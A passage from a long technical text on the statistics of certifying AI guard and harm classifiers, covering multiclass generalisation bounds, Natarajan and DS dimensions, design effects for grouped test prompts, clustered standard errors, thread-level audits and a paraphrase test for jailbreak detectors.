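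The same card quotes an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the benchmark has 542 prompts in three risk tiers, one of them benign. Even if all 542 had been requests to refuse, the interval around 82.9% would be more than six percentage points wide, and the intervals for single tiers must be wider. SecureBio also found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. An operator who relies on a certificate for such a system has to check that the provider is still running the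 version that passed the test.

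## The multi-class support vector machine: how bounds grow with the number of classes

The number of categories affects bounds computed from training data, but not a held-out certificate for a guard model's overall error rate. With more categories, training chooses from a richer set of classifiers, which is more likely to contain one that fits the training labels by chance.

A generalisation bound allows for this by holding for every classifier in the set at once. A team with only 40 self-harm messages might want such a bound so that it can train on all 40 and keep none for testing. Another team might want one because it searches through too many classifiers to list them in advance and divide δ among them.

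The multi-class support vector machine, a linear classifier that Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed in the early 2000s, is a good case for studying how these bounds depend on k. Between 2002 and 2017, researchers reduced the dependence for this algorithm from k² to a power of log k through better proofs alone.

### Scores and margins

A linear classifier represents each text as a list x of d numbers, called features. The features might be word counts or the internal activations of a language model, as in the linear probe that Anthropic uses for its first-stage check. For each class j, the classifier has a weight vector w_j, also with d numbers. It computes the class's score, w_j · x, by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products, then assigns the text to the class with the highest score.

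The margin is the gap between the score of the true class y and the best score among the others:

margin = w_y · x − max (over j ≠ y) w_j · x.

Suppose a fraud message scores 1.1 for fraud, 0.9 for benign and less for every other category. Its margin is 0.2, so the classifier is narrowly right. If the message were actually benign, the margin would be −0.2 and the classifier would be wrong.

Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing a single decision, so a margin means something only relative to the size of the weights. The support vector machine therefore looks for small weights that still give each training example a margin of at least 1. It minimises

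½ Σ (length of w_j)² + C Σ max(0, 1 − margin of example i),

where the constant C sets the balance between the two aims. Write Λ for the combined length of the weights, the square root of the sum of the squared lengths.

A margin bound for this machine typically has three terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with combined weight length at most Λ satisfies

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below ρ) + (complexity term)/ρ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

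The threshold ρ is chosen in advance. A higher ρ puts more training examples below the threshold but shrinks the complexity term. The number of classes affects the bound through that term. All the bounds below assume independent training examples, although researchers have extended some to weakly dependent time series.

### Rademacher complexity: how well a set of classifiers fits coin flips

To measure complexity, replace the labels with coin flips and see how well the best function in the set can match them. If σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions h is

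R = average over the flips of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if a function class fits random noise badly, its performance on the training data reliably predicts its true performance.

A set with one function has complexity zero, because the flips cancel on average. A set that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has complexity 1, and a perfect fit to the training data is then no evidence of accuracy on new texts. The functions h(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1, fall in between when every text has the single feature x = 1. The best w is +1 when heads outnumber tails and −1 otherwise, so the maximum is the absolute difference between the numbers of heads and tails, divided by n. This averages 0.375 with four texts and about 0.08 with 100. The average difference grows roughly as √n, so the complexity falls as 1/√n.

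For linear functions with weights of length at most Λ and feature vectors of length at most B, the complexity is at most ΛB/√n. This bound does not depend on the number of features, so margin bounds suit text, which may have thousands.

### From k² to log k

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, bounded the error of multi-class classifiers in terms of R, the complexity of a single class's scores. Their complexity term is 8k(2k − 1)R. The factor k comes from treating the k possible true labels separately and adding the results. For each label, the margin is one score minus the maximum of k − 1 others. The single score contributes R and, by a lemma in the same paper, the maximum contributes at most 2(k − 1)R, for a total of at most (2k − 1)R.

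Later accounts disagree on whether this bound is quadratic or linear in k. The theorem's bound is quadratic, and the linear growth appears in the lemma about the maximum.

Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed (2014), in *Multi-Class Deep Boosting*, removed one factor of k by changing the definition of the margin. They subtracted a fixed θ from the true class's score and included the result in the maximum over the other classes' scores, so the maximum runs over all k classes. In the fraud example with θ = 0.5, the reduced fraud score is 0.6. The maximum is still the benign score of 0.9, so the margin is still 0.2. A margin larger than 0.5 would be cut to 0.5. The new margin is never above the old one, so a bound based on it is still valid. Since the maximum now covers the same k classes for every text, the proof no longer has to handle each true label separately, and the complexity term drops to 4kR.

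The next improvement came from using the limit on the weights. The support vector machine restricts the combined length of the weight vectors, so if one is long the others must be short. The lemma on the maximum does not use this restriction and allows each of the k classes a weight vector of length Λ. With two classes and one feature, the permitted weights (w₁, w₂) form a disc of radius Λ, but the lemma replaces the disc with the square around it. The corners of the square are √2 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc, and with k classes this factor becomes √k.

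Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-class SVMs*, kept the disc. They replaced the coin flips with normally distributed random numbers, which let them use Slepian's lemma, a result that compares the maxima of two Gaussian processes. The lemma turns the maximum over classes into a sum in which all the weight vectors are chosen together:

average of [ max Σ_i Σ_j g_ij (w_j · x_i) ] ≤ ΛB√(kn),

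where each g_ij is an independent normal random number. The maximum equals Λ times the length of a random vector with k blocks, and each block has a mean squared length of at most nB². Dividing by n gives ΛB√(k/n), compared with kΛB/√n when each class is maximised separately. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, found a second route to the same square root.

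The 2015 paper also has a bound that grows logarithmically with the number of classes, but for a different machine, which limits the sum of the p-th powers of the weight vectors' lengths instead of the sum of their squares. For 100 classes, the bound becomes logarithmic only when p is below about 1.12. At p = 1, the limit applies to the sum of the lengths, so 100 equally long weight vectors can each have length at most Λ/100, compared with Λ/10 in the standard machine, where p = 2. Much of the improvement in the bound therefore comes from allowing fewer classifiers. The change still raised accuracy by up to 1% on benchmark datasets.

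Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, proved a bound for the standard machine that grows logarithmically with the number of classes. They measured the difference between two classifiers by the largest change in any score, whereas the earlier proof added up the changes in all k scores. The largest change is enough because a margin is the gap between two scores, so if no score changes by more than 0.1, no margin changes by more than 0.2, however many classes there are.

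The calculation replaces each of the n training texts with k artificial points, one per class. Point j has the text's features in block j and zeros in the other k − 1 blocks. A single weight vector, made by joining w₁, …, w_k end to end, then reproduces all the scores. The complexity on these nk points is at most ΛB/√(nk). Translating this back to the k-class problem multiplies it by √k, which cancels the √k in the denominator, so the bound depends on k only through logarithms. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (2025) uses the same enlarged sample to study classifiers trained by gradient descent.

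### What the constants hide

All of these complexity terms shrink roughly as 1/√n, so offsetting a factor of g takes g² times as much data. With k = 100 classes, offsetting a factor of ln k takes about 21 times as much data, √k takes 100 times, k takes 10,000 times and k² takes 100 million times.

These multipliers are misleading on their own because the constants differ greatly. Let r = ΛB/ρ, which compares the size of the weights with the margin. The table gives each complexity term as a multiple of r/√n. The last two columns show the number of training examples needed to bring the term below 1 when r = 1. The term must at least be below 1 for the bound to be informative, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

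| Bound | Multiple of r/√n | Examples for 5 classes | Examples for 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (2002) | 8k(2k − 1) | 130,000 | 25 billion |
| Linear (2014) | 4k | 400 | 160,000 |
| Square root | 4√(2πk) | 500 | 10,000 |
| Logarithmic (2017) | 54(1 + (log₂(√2 n^1.5 k))^1.5) | 260 million | 360 million |

The logarithmic bound hardly changes between 5 and 100 classes, but it starts so high that its slow growth doesn't help. With a million training examples, it is smaller than the square-root bound only when there are more than about 4 million classes. This makes it an advance for problems such as product recommendation, which may have that many labels, but harm policies have far fewer. The square-root bound is itself smaller than the linear one only when there are seven or more classes.

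The assumption that r = 1 is also generous. Suppose the classifier reaches margin ρ on at least one text in every class. Averaging that text's margins over its k − 1 rivals shows that w_y must lie at least ρ(k − 1)/(kB) from the mean of all the weight vectors. Squaring this and adding over the k classes gives

r ≥ (k − 1)/√k,

which is 1.8 for 5 classes and 9.9 for 100. The square-root bound then becomes at least 10(k − 1)/√n, which is linear in k again. The linear bound depends on the longest single weight vector instead of the combined length, and the same argument gives at least 4(k − 1)/√n. When all the weight vectors are equally long, the older bound is therefore the better one. The square-root bound has the advantage when a few classes have long weight vectors and the rest have short ones.

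Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, prove a bound that does help when the weight vectors are equally long. The bound is about √k times the complexity of the most complex single score, up to logarithmic factors. For a moderate number of classes, those factors matter as much as the √k.

For a five-class linear classifier trained on 100,000 labelled messages, the complexity term in the linear bound is about 5 percentage points at best. The confidence term adds 1.3 points, and any training examples with low margins add more. In the worked example, a program that called every message benign had an error rate of only 1%, so a bound of at least 6% cannot show that the trained classifier is better than that program. With 13 classes, the complexity term alone would be at least 15 points.

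Useful error bounds are even harder to get for neural networks. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a bound of this general type that is below 100% for networks with few layers. A team that trains only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model can use the linear bounds, as long as the language model's training data did not include the same examples.

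### The Natarajan dimension

Margin bounds describe the classifiers that one algorithm can produce. A more general question is how many training examples any algorithm needs to learn a given set of classifiers, whatever the distribution of texts. In the "realizable" case, some classifier in the set makes no errors, and the learner has to get its error rate below ε. In the "agnostic" case, every classifier may make errors, and the learner has to get its error rate within ε of the lowest in the set.

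For two classes, the error bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest group of texts that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. Balas Natarajan extended the idea to more classes in the late 1980s. In his version, the set shatters a group of texts if each text can be given two different candidate labels such that, for every way of picking one candidate per text, some classifier in the set assigns exactly those labels. The Natarajan dimension, written Nat below, is the size of the largest group the set can shatter.

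*Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (Liu and Li, 2026) gives an example with three classes, here called benign, fraud and hate, three features and five texts. The starting weight vectors for the classes are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With these weights, two classes tie for the highest score on each text, and the third scores clearly lower.

| Text | Features | Benign score | Fraud score | Hate score | Candidate labels |
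|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | benign, fraud |
| B | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | benign, fraud |
| C | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | benign, hate |
| D | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | benign, hate |
| E | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | fraud, hate |

Small changes to the weights can break the five ties in any combination. Changing fraud's second weight breaks the tie on text A. Changing its third weight then breaks the tie on B without affecting A, because A's third feature is zero. In the same way, changing hate's first weight breaks the tie on C, and changing its third weight breaks the tie on D. Finally, changing fraud's first weight breaks the tie on E. This doesn't affect A or B, because their first feature is zero, or C or D, because fraud's score on them is too low for a small change to matter. All 32 combinations are possible, so the Natarajan dimension is at least 5.

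It is exactly 5. For d features and k classes, both at least three, Liu and Li prove that the dimension is

Nat = d(k − 1) − 1,

for linear classifiers without a constant term whose weight vectors all differ. Earlier work had given a lower bound of (d − 1)(k − 1) and an upper bound of dk, which Pan and Li improved to d(k − 1) in 2026. Roughly speaking, d(k − 1) is the number of weights left after setting one class's weights to zero, which is harmless because only differences between scores matter. One more degree of freedom is lost because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision.

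### Where log k enters

With a finite number of labels, a set of classifiers is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite. In the agnostic case, ignoring constants, the number of training examples needed lies between

(Nat + ln(1/δ))/ε² and (Nat × ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The lower limit means that for some distribution of texts, every algorithm needs about that many labelled texts. The proof is the same as for two classes, because each text in a shattered group has two candidate labels and a learner that has not seen the text can only guess between them.

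The ln k in the upper limit comes from counting. Infinitely many classifiers can assign only a finite number of different labellings to n texts. The multiclass version of Sauer's lemma, which *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also uses, bounds that number. In one form, the bound is

n^Nat × k^(2 Nat).

The k² appears because there are nearly k²/2 pairs of candidate labels for each text. Dividing δ among the labellings, as in the bound for a list of classifiers, introduces the logarithm of the number of labellings, Nat × (ln n + 2 ln k). The full proof also needs a second sample, because the labellings depend on the training texts.

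For linear classifiers, the sample size depends on k through the Natarajan dimension, which grows in proportion to k − 1, and through an additional factor of ln k in the upper limit. Lei and colleagues state the resulting bound on the gap between training error and true error as √(dk ln k/n), ignoring constants. Unlike a margin bound, this bound gets worse with every added feature, even if the feature gets almost no weight.

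### When the number of labels is unlimited

The upper limit tends to infinity as k does. Natarajan left open whether a finite Natarajan dimension would still be enough for learning. The question matters for systems with open-ended output, such as those that name harms in free text instead of choosing from a list.

Part of the difficulty is that fitting the training data is no longer a reliable strategy. For example, suppose each classifier has its own set A of harmful texts, labels every text in A with a code that identifies A, and labels all other texts "other". The task is easy because a single harmful training example reveals the whole classifier. If every training example is labelled "other", a sensible learner predicts "other" everywhere. But another learner could choose the classifier whose harmful set contains every text outside the training data, which also fits the training labels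 perfectly but is wrong on almost every new text.

Success therefore depends on which perfectly fitting classifier the learner chooses. Natarajan's other measure, the graph dimension, determines whether training error is close to true error for every classifier in the set, and it can be infinite even when learning is possible. According to *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025), the Natarajan dimension gives a lower bound on the sample size and the graph dimension gives an upper bound.

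Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, answered Natarajan's question. They constructed a set of classifiers with a Natarajan dimension of 1 that no algorithm can learn. They also proved that a different quantity, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, is finite exactly when learning is possible.

The DS dimension replaces the two fixed candidate labels per text with a weaker condition. A finite collection of labellings of d texts is a pseudo-cube if, for each labelling and each text, the collection contains another labelling that differs only on that text. The DS dimension is the largest number of texts for which the set of classifiers produces a pseudo-cube.

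A small example shows the difference. Suppose a set of classifiers can label two texts in six ways:

- weapons, weapons
- weapons, fraud
- fraud, fraud
- fraud, hate
- hate, hate
- hate, weapons

Each labelling differs from the one below it on exactly one text, and the last differs from the first on exactly one text. The text that changes alternates, so every labelling has one neighbour that differs only on the first text and one that differs only on the second. The six labellings therefore form a pseudo-cube, and the DS dimension is 2. But the Natarajan dimension is 1, because shattering both texts would require two labels for the first text that can each occur with the same two labels for the second. Here, any two labels for the first text have only one label for the second in common.

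The neighbours make learning hard. If somebody picks one of the six labellings at random and reveals the label of the first text, two labels remain equally likely for the second, so a learner can only guess. In any pseudo-cube with d texts, a learner must likewise guess a hidden label, however many of the other labels it has seen. If the DS dimension is infinite, there are pseudo-cubes with arbitrarily many texts, so some labels stay hidden however large the sample is. A finite DS dimension is therefore necessary for learning. Showing that it is also sufficient was the much harder part of the 2022 result.

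### Sample sizes up to 2026

Brukhim and colleagues gave an upper bound proportional to DS^1.5/ε in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors, while the best lower bound was proportional to DS/ε. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, closed this gap by proving a conjecture that Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014. There is an algorithm that reaches an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

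n = 9.64 × (DS + ln(2/δ))/ε

training examples. Apart from the constant, no algorithm can do better in general. The number of labels does not appear except through the DS dimension.

For the agnostic case, Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, found that two dimensions matter. Their algorithm first learns a short list of plausible labels for each text and then learns to choose among them. Combined with Pabbaraju's result, the number of examples is, up to logarithmic factors,

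DS/ε + (Nat + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The DS dimension determines how many examples are needed to find a short list of labels, and the Natarajan dimension determines how many are needed to choose from that list. The Natarajan term is the larger one when ε is small, so the Natarajan dimension still determines how much data a very accurate result needs, although it had seemed obsolete after 2022. The list has to include the correct label on every example the best classifier gets right, not just as often as that classifier is right. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a list includes the correct label twice as often as the best classifier predicts it, but leaves out the one label that matters, and any classifier choosing from the list is nearly always wrong.

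Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, connected the two cases. If the best classifier in the set has error rate L*, the extra error after n examples is, up to logarithmic factors,

√(L* × Nat/n) + DS/n.

The first term disappears when L* is zero, leaving the bound for the realizable case. If the best classifier errs on 1% of texts instead of 50%, this term requires a fiftieth as much data. As with a test sample, this is because an error rate near zero varies less than one near 50%. The bound holds for any finite number of labels, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorems.

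Pabbaraju and Li et al. both also study list learning, in which the learner may return several labels and errs only if the true one is missing. This resembles a harm classifier that passes its three most likely categories to a human reviewer. By November 2026, research had moved on to tasks in which each example has several correct answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that the DS dimension alone no longer determines what is learnable in such tasks when the set of labels is infinite.

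### How these results apply to a harm classifier

A harm policy has perhaps 5 to 27 labels, so a finite Natarajan dimension is enough to guarantee that its classifiers can be learned. The DS dimension can be much larger than the Natarajan dimension only when there are many labels. For a fixed list of harm categories, the growth of the Natarajan dimension matters more than the gap between the two dimensions.

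A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a Natarajan dimension of 3,999 for 5 classes and 11,999 for 13. The DS dimension is at least as large, so for a 1% error rate Pabbaraju's formula requires at least 3.9 million training examples with 5 classes and 11.6 million with 13. Practical classifiers often need far fewer, because these figures cover the worst possible distribution of texts, and because features from a good language model separate the categories well. The guarantee also applies only to a particular algorithm, a majority vote over predictors designed for the proof, and not to a support vector machine or a fine-tuned guard model.

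A team that adds categories should therefore expect to collect more training data, but it can estimate the new classifier's overall error from a fresh sample of the same size as before.

Generalisation bounds don't help the team with only 40 self-harm messages either. If it trains on all of them, the confidence term in a bound on just the self-harm error is 64 percentage points, and the complexity term is added to that. If it instead sets aside 20 at random and the finished classifier catches all 20, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 14%.

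## Texts grouped by author, thread or template

The 14% bound from 20 self-harm messages holds only if the messages are independent. Suppose five people wrote four messages each. If the classifier misses one message because of the writer's slang, it will probably miss that person's other three as well. In the extreme case, where it catches either all of a person's messages or none, the sample amounts to five independent examples, and the bound rises to 45%.

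Labelled safety data often come in groups like these, partly because groups are easy to collect. A red-teamer who finds a promising attack sends many variations of it, as in Anthropic's bounty campaigns. Benchmark builders insert a list of topics into one template or ask a language model to paraphrase each request. Separate benchmarks also overlap. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) merged existing sets of jailbreak prompts and removed queries with the same meaning, leaving 417 distinct harmful prompts.

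Grouping can also inflate scores on a held-out test. If an author's texts appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can learn that author's habits and score better than it would on texts by new authors. Anglin therefore recommends putting all of an author's texts in the same set, unless the classifier will only be used on those same authors. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly split the data for a chatbot defence trained on simulated attacks. They built the conversations from a list of harmful requests and divided the requests, rather than the conversations, between training and testing.

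### Intra-group correlation and the design effect

Suppose each group has its own error rate, and the average over all groups is p. The intra-group correlation is

ρ = (variance of the error rate between groups) / (p(1 − p)),

where p(1 − p) is the total variance of a single result, counted as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If every group has the same error rate, ρ is zero. If the classifier gets either every text in a group right or every text wrong, ρ is 1.

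In a group of m texts, the variance of the number of errors has two parts. The texts themselves contribute mp(1 − p), as they would if they were independent. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of texts adds another ρp(1 − p), because errors tend to occur together. Dividing the total by mp(1 − p) gives the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent texts that would give an equally precise estimate. With groups of 50, a correlation of only 0.02 is enough to cut it nearly in half.

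The formula assumes that the groups are independent and equal in size. When sizes differ moderately, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

### No errors on 2,000 prompts from 40 templates

Suppose a guard model catches all of 2,000 harmful prompts, 50 from each of 40 templates. The table shows the upper bound on its miss rate for several values of ρ, calculated by putting the effective sample size into the formula for a sample with no errors.

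| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 1,342 | 0.22% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 339 | 0.88% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 78 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 7.2% |

The highest bound is nearly 50 times the lowest, and analysts cannot tell from the data which row is right. They estimate ρ by checking whether errors are concentrated in a few groups, but here there are no errors, so they have to assume a value or count each template once.

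Counting each template once gives the bound of 7.2% without any assumption about ρ. The first prompt from each template gives 40 independent prompts, none of them misclassified, however strongly the prompts within a template are related. The bound does require the 40 templates to be a random sample of the templates that matter, which is hard to arrange when attackers invent new ones.

An assumed ρ could come from an earlier version of the classifier that made some errors on the same templates. But the new version may have a different ρ, so reporting the bound for several values of ρ is safer.

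The effective sample size is also an approximation here. It matches the variance of the grouped sample, but not necessarily its chance of containing no errors. With ρ = 0.1, the exact bound depends on how miss rates vary between templates. The bound is 0.43% if they follow a beta distribution. It rises to 0.77% in the least favourable case, where the classifier misses about 11% of the prompts from a few templates and none from the others. The 0.88% in the table is therefore slightly cautious.

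Writing more prompts from the same templates soon stops helping. If ρ is 0.1, prompts from 40 templates can never give more information than 40/0.1, or 400, independent prompts, so the bound cannot fall below 0.75% however many prompts the tester writes. Adding templates helps more. To certify a miss rate below 1%, the tester needs 1,800 prompts with no misses at 50 per template, but only 570 at ten per template. The smaller test requires 57 templates instead of 36.

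### Standard errors when some errors occur

If the classifier does make errors, the sample provides evidence about how strongly they bunch. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced language-model testers to the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Let s_i be the result for text i, let s̄ be the average result, and let SE₀ be the ordinary standard error. Then

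SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different texts from the same group. Two errors in one group add a large positive term. If results within groups are unrelated, the terms tend to cancel and leave the ordinary standard error. If they are identical within groups, the formula treats each group as a single observation.

Suppose the guard model had missed 20 of the 2,000 prompts, or 1%. The ordinary standard error would be 0.22 percentage points, regardless of which templates the misses came from. If all 20 came from one template, the clustered standard error would be 0.99 points, more than four times as large. If each came from a different template, it would be 0.16 points, slightly below the ordinary figure because the misses would be spread more evenly than expected by chance.

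Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so the questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. These tests measure ability, not safety, but a benchmark with each harmful request translated into ten languages has the same structure as MGSM.

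With no errors, every term in the formula is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero and the interval has zero width, the same fault as the Wald interval. The clustered interval can also fail when there are only a few errors. If all 20 misses were in one template, the 95% interval would run from −0.9% to 2.9%, even though an error rate can't be negative.

### Bowyer and colleagues' beta-binomial simulations

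Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered interval on simulated data with a known true accuracy. For each simulation, they drew the overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then drew each group's accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), which has mean θ. The number of right answers in a group therefore has a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success probability varies from group to group. The correlation between answers in the same group is ρ = 1/(d + 1), so a small d means strong correlation.

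The ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not keep their nominal coverage in small samples. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also failed to, because both assume independent answers. Only a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. To compute it, the researchers drew many pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions, weighted each pair by how well it predicted the observed results, and took the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

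The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it the same distributions that had generated the data. When they generated data from other distributions, its coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal intervals.

Unlike the clustered standard error, the Bayesian method gives a usable answer when no errors are observed. For the 2,000 clean prompts from 40 templates, the one-sided 95% bound is about 4%. But this bound depends heavily on the starting distribution for d, which gives a 50% chance that ρ is above 0.59 and about one chance in 8,000 that it is below 0.1. The method replaces a single assumed value of ρ with an assumed distribution, and an analyst who expects weak correlation would have to change that distribution.

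### Adjusting intervals for texts from the same person

Anglin simulated weaker correlation in a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy varied from person to person, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so ρ was about 0.11. Each sample contained between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti-Coull interval, which performs well on independent texts, contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.11, or 4.2, predicts almost exactly this coverage, because it implies that the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been. With three texts per person, the design effect is only 1.2, and bootstrap intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 92% of the time.

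Replacing n with the effective sample size corrects most of the error but not all of it, because an estimate of the variation between people is itself uncertain when there are few people. Anglin therefore also multiplies the effective sample size by

(z/t)²,

where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of people minus one. The factor is 0.88 for 20 people and 0.50 for five. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the first adjustment alone gave the Agresti-Coull interval a coverage of 93.0%, and the two together gave 94.7%. The Wilson interval also worked well with both adjustments.

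Even after adjustment for grouping, the Wald interval contained the true rate too rarely, because it does so at rates near 100% even when texts are independent. With 20 independent texts and a true recall of 95%, the Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals each contained the true recall only 66% of the time.

Two versions of the bootstrap account for groups. The cluster bootstrap draws people at random with replacement and keeps all the texts of each person it draws. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws each chosen person's texts, which makes the intervals wider. Anglin tested both versions with and without an invented extra person who had one correct and one incorrect classification. The extra person keeps the interval from having zero width when the sample contains no errors.

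With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap with the extra person covered close to 95%, while the hierarchical version was wider than necessary. With about 30, the hierarchical version was better, covering 94.7% at 20 people compared with 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap, both with the extra person. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models. The library resamples whole groups, as the cluster bootstrap does, so its intervals may be too narrow when a test has few groups with many items each.

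In the simulations, a fixed number of labels also gives a more precise estimate when the texts come from more people. With 400 labels, an accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if each person contributes ten texts and 9.3 points if each contributes 50.

When Anglin drew 1,200 individual texts at random from the whole population, the ordinary intervals covered the true error rate about 95% of the time, even though error rates still differed between the people who wrote the texts. As in the audit of a fixed corpus, grouping matters only when texts from the same group are sampled together.

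All the simulations of grouped data used an average accuracy of 90%, so errors were fairly common. A good harm classifier may produce too few errors to estimate ρ. Anglin points out that researchers have not collected typical values of ρ for text classifiers, as education researchers have for classrooms. Until they do, a tester who finds no errors in a sample has little basis for choosing between a ρ of 0.01 and one of 0.1.

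### Comments in threads

Errors within a group can be correlated because its texts share a harmless feature that the classifier mistakes for harm. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that the word "you" and its related forms are such a feature. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those with none of these words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

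These words are more common deeper in an argument, where people address one another directly. They appear in 23% of the non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. False positives are therefore concentrated in long exchanges. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in clearly non-toxic replies, Haiku's flag rate for those replies fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

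The comments form 270,967 threads under 57,769 articles, an average of 4.6 comments per thread and 22 per article. If ρ were 0.1 at both levels, labelling whole threads would give a design effect of about 1.4, and labelling every comment under an article would give about 3.1. Both would be higher if a few long threads contained many of the comments.

Yue and Vance designed an audit called Threadsafe for questions about threads, such as whether toxicity increases with each level of reply. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the human labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Agreement between a classifier and human raters is a poor measure of this kind of distortion because it is calculated across comments from all levels.

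A Threadsafe audit starts with people labelling a small pilot sample. A statistical model then predicts how people would label every comment, using the classifier's score, the scores of some cheaper classifiers and the comment's place in the thread. People label four more batches, and the auditors refit the model before each one. A comment is more likely to be selected for a batch if it has a large influence on the estimate and the model is unsure of its label. The final estimate combines the model's predictions with a correction from the labelled comments, each weighted by one over its chance of selection, as in Pinterest's system. For totals and trends, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor.

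The researchers simulated 500 audits for each combination of corpus, classifier and labelling budget, using corpora in which people had already labelled every comment. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time on average, and 91.6% in the worst case. Uniform random sampling averaged 94.2% but fell to 80% in its worst case. Some of the statistics depend heavily on comments in small threads, and a uniform sample may contain very few of those comments. With 250 labels, uniform sampling averaged 90.3% and Threadsafe 94.9%.

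With 1,000 labels, the typical margin of error for the trend in news comments was 0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. With 8,000 labels the margin was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.

Threadsafe needs no estimate of ρ because the corpus is fixed and the auditors know each comment's chance of selection. Its intervals cover patterns in that corpus, so they do not guarantee a classifier's error rate on future threads.

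Some questions require several labels from the same thread. In the news comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. Yue and Vance prove that a sample with at most one comment per thread cannot give an unbiased estimate of how often a toxic comment gets a toxic reply. Similarly, taking one text per group is the most efficient way to estimate an error rate, but estimating ρ, the correlation within groups, requires at least some groups with two or more labelled texts.

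### An exact test from paraphrases

If a tester counts paraphrases of a prompt as separate prompts, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of prompts counted. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) instead uses paraphrases as a comparison group for the original prompt.

Suppose a tester has a harmless prompt and 19 paraphrases of it, and a jailbreak detector gives all 20 a score. If the original is no different from the paraphrases in any way that affects the score, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. Its chance of having the highest score is then one in 20. In general, with K paraphrases, the p-value is

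(1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high as the original)/(K + 1).

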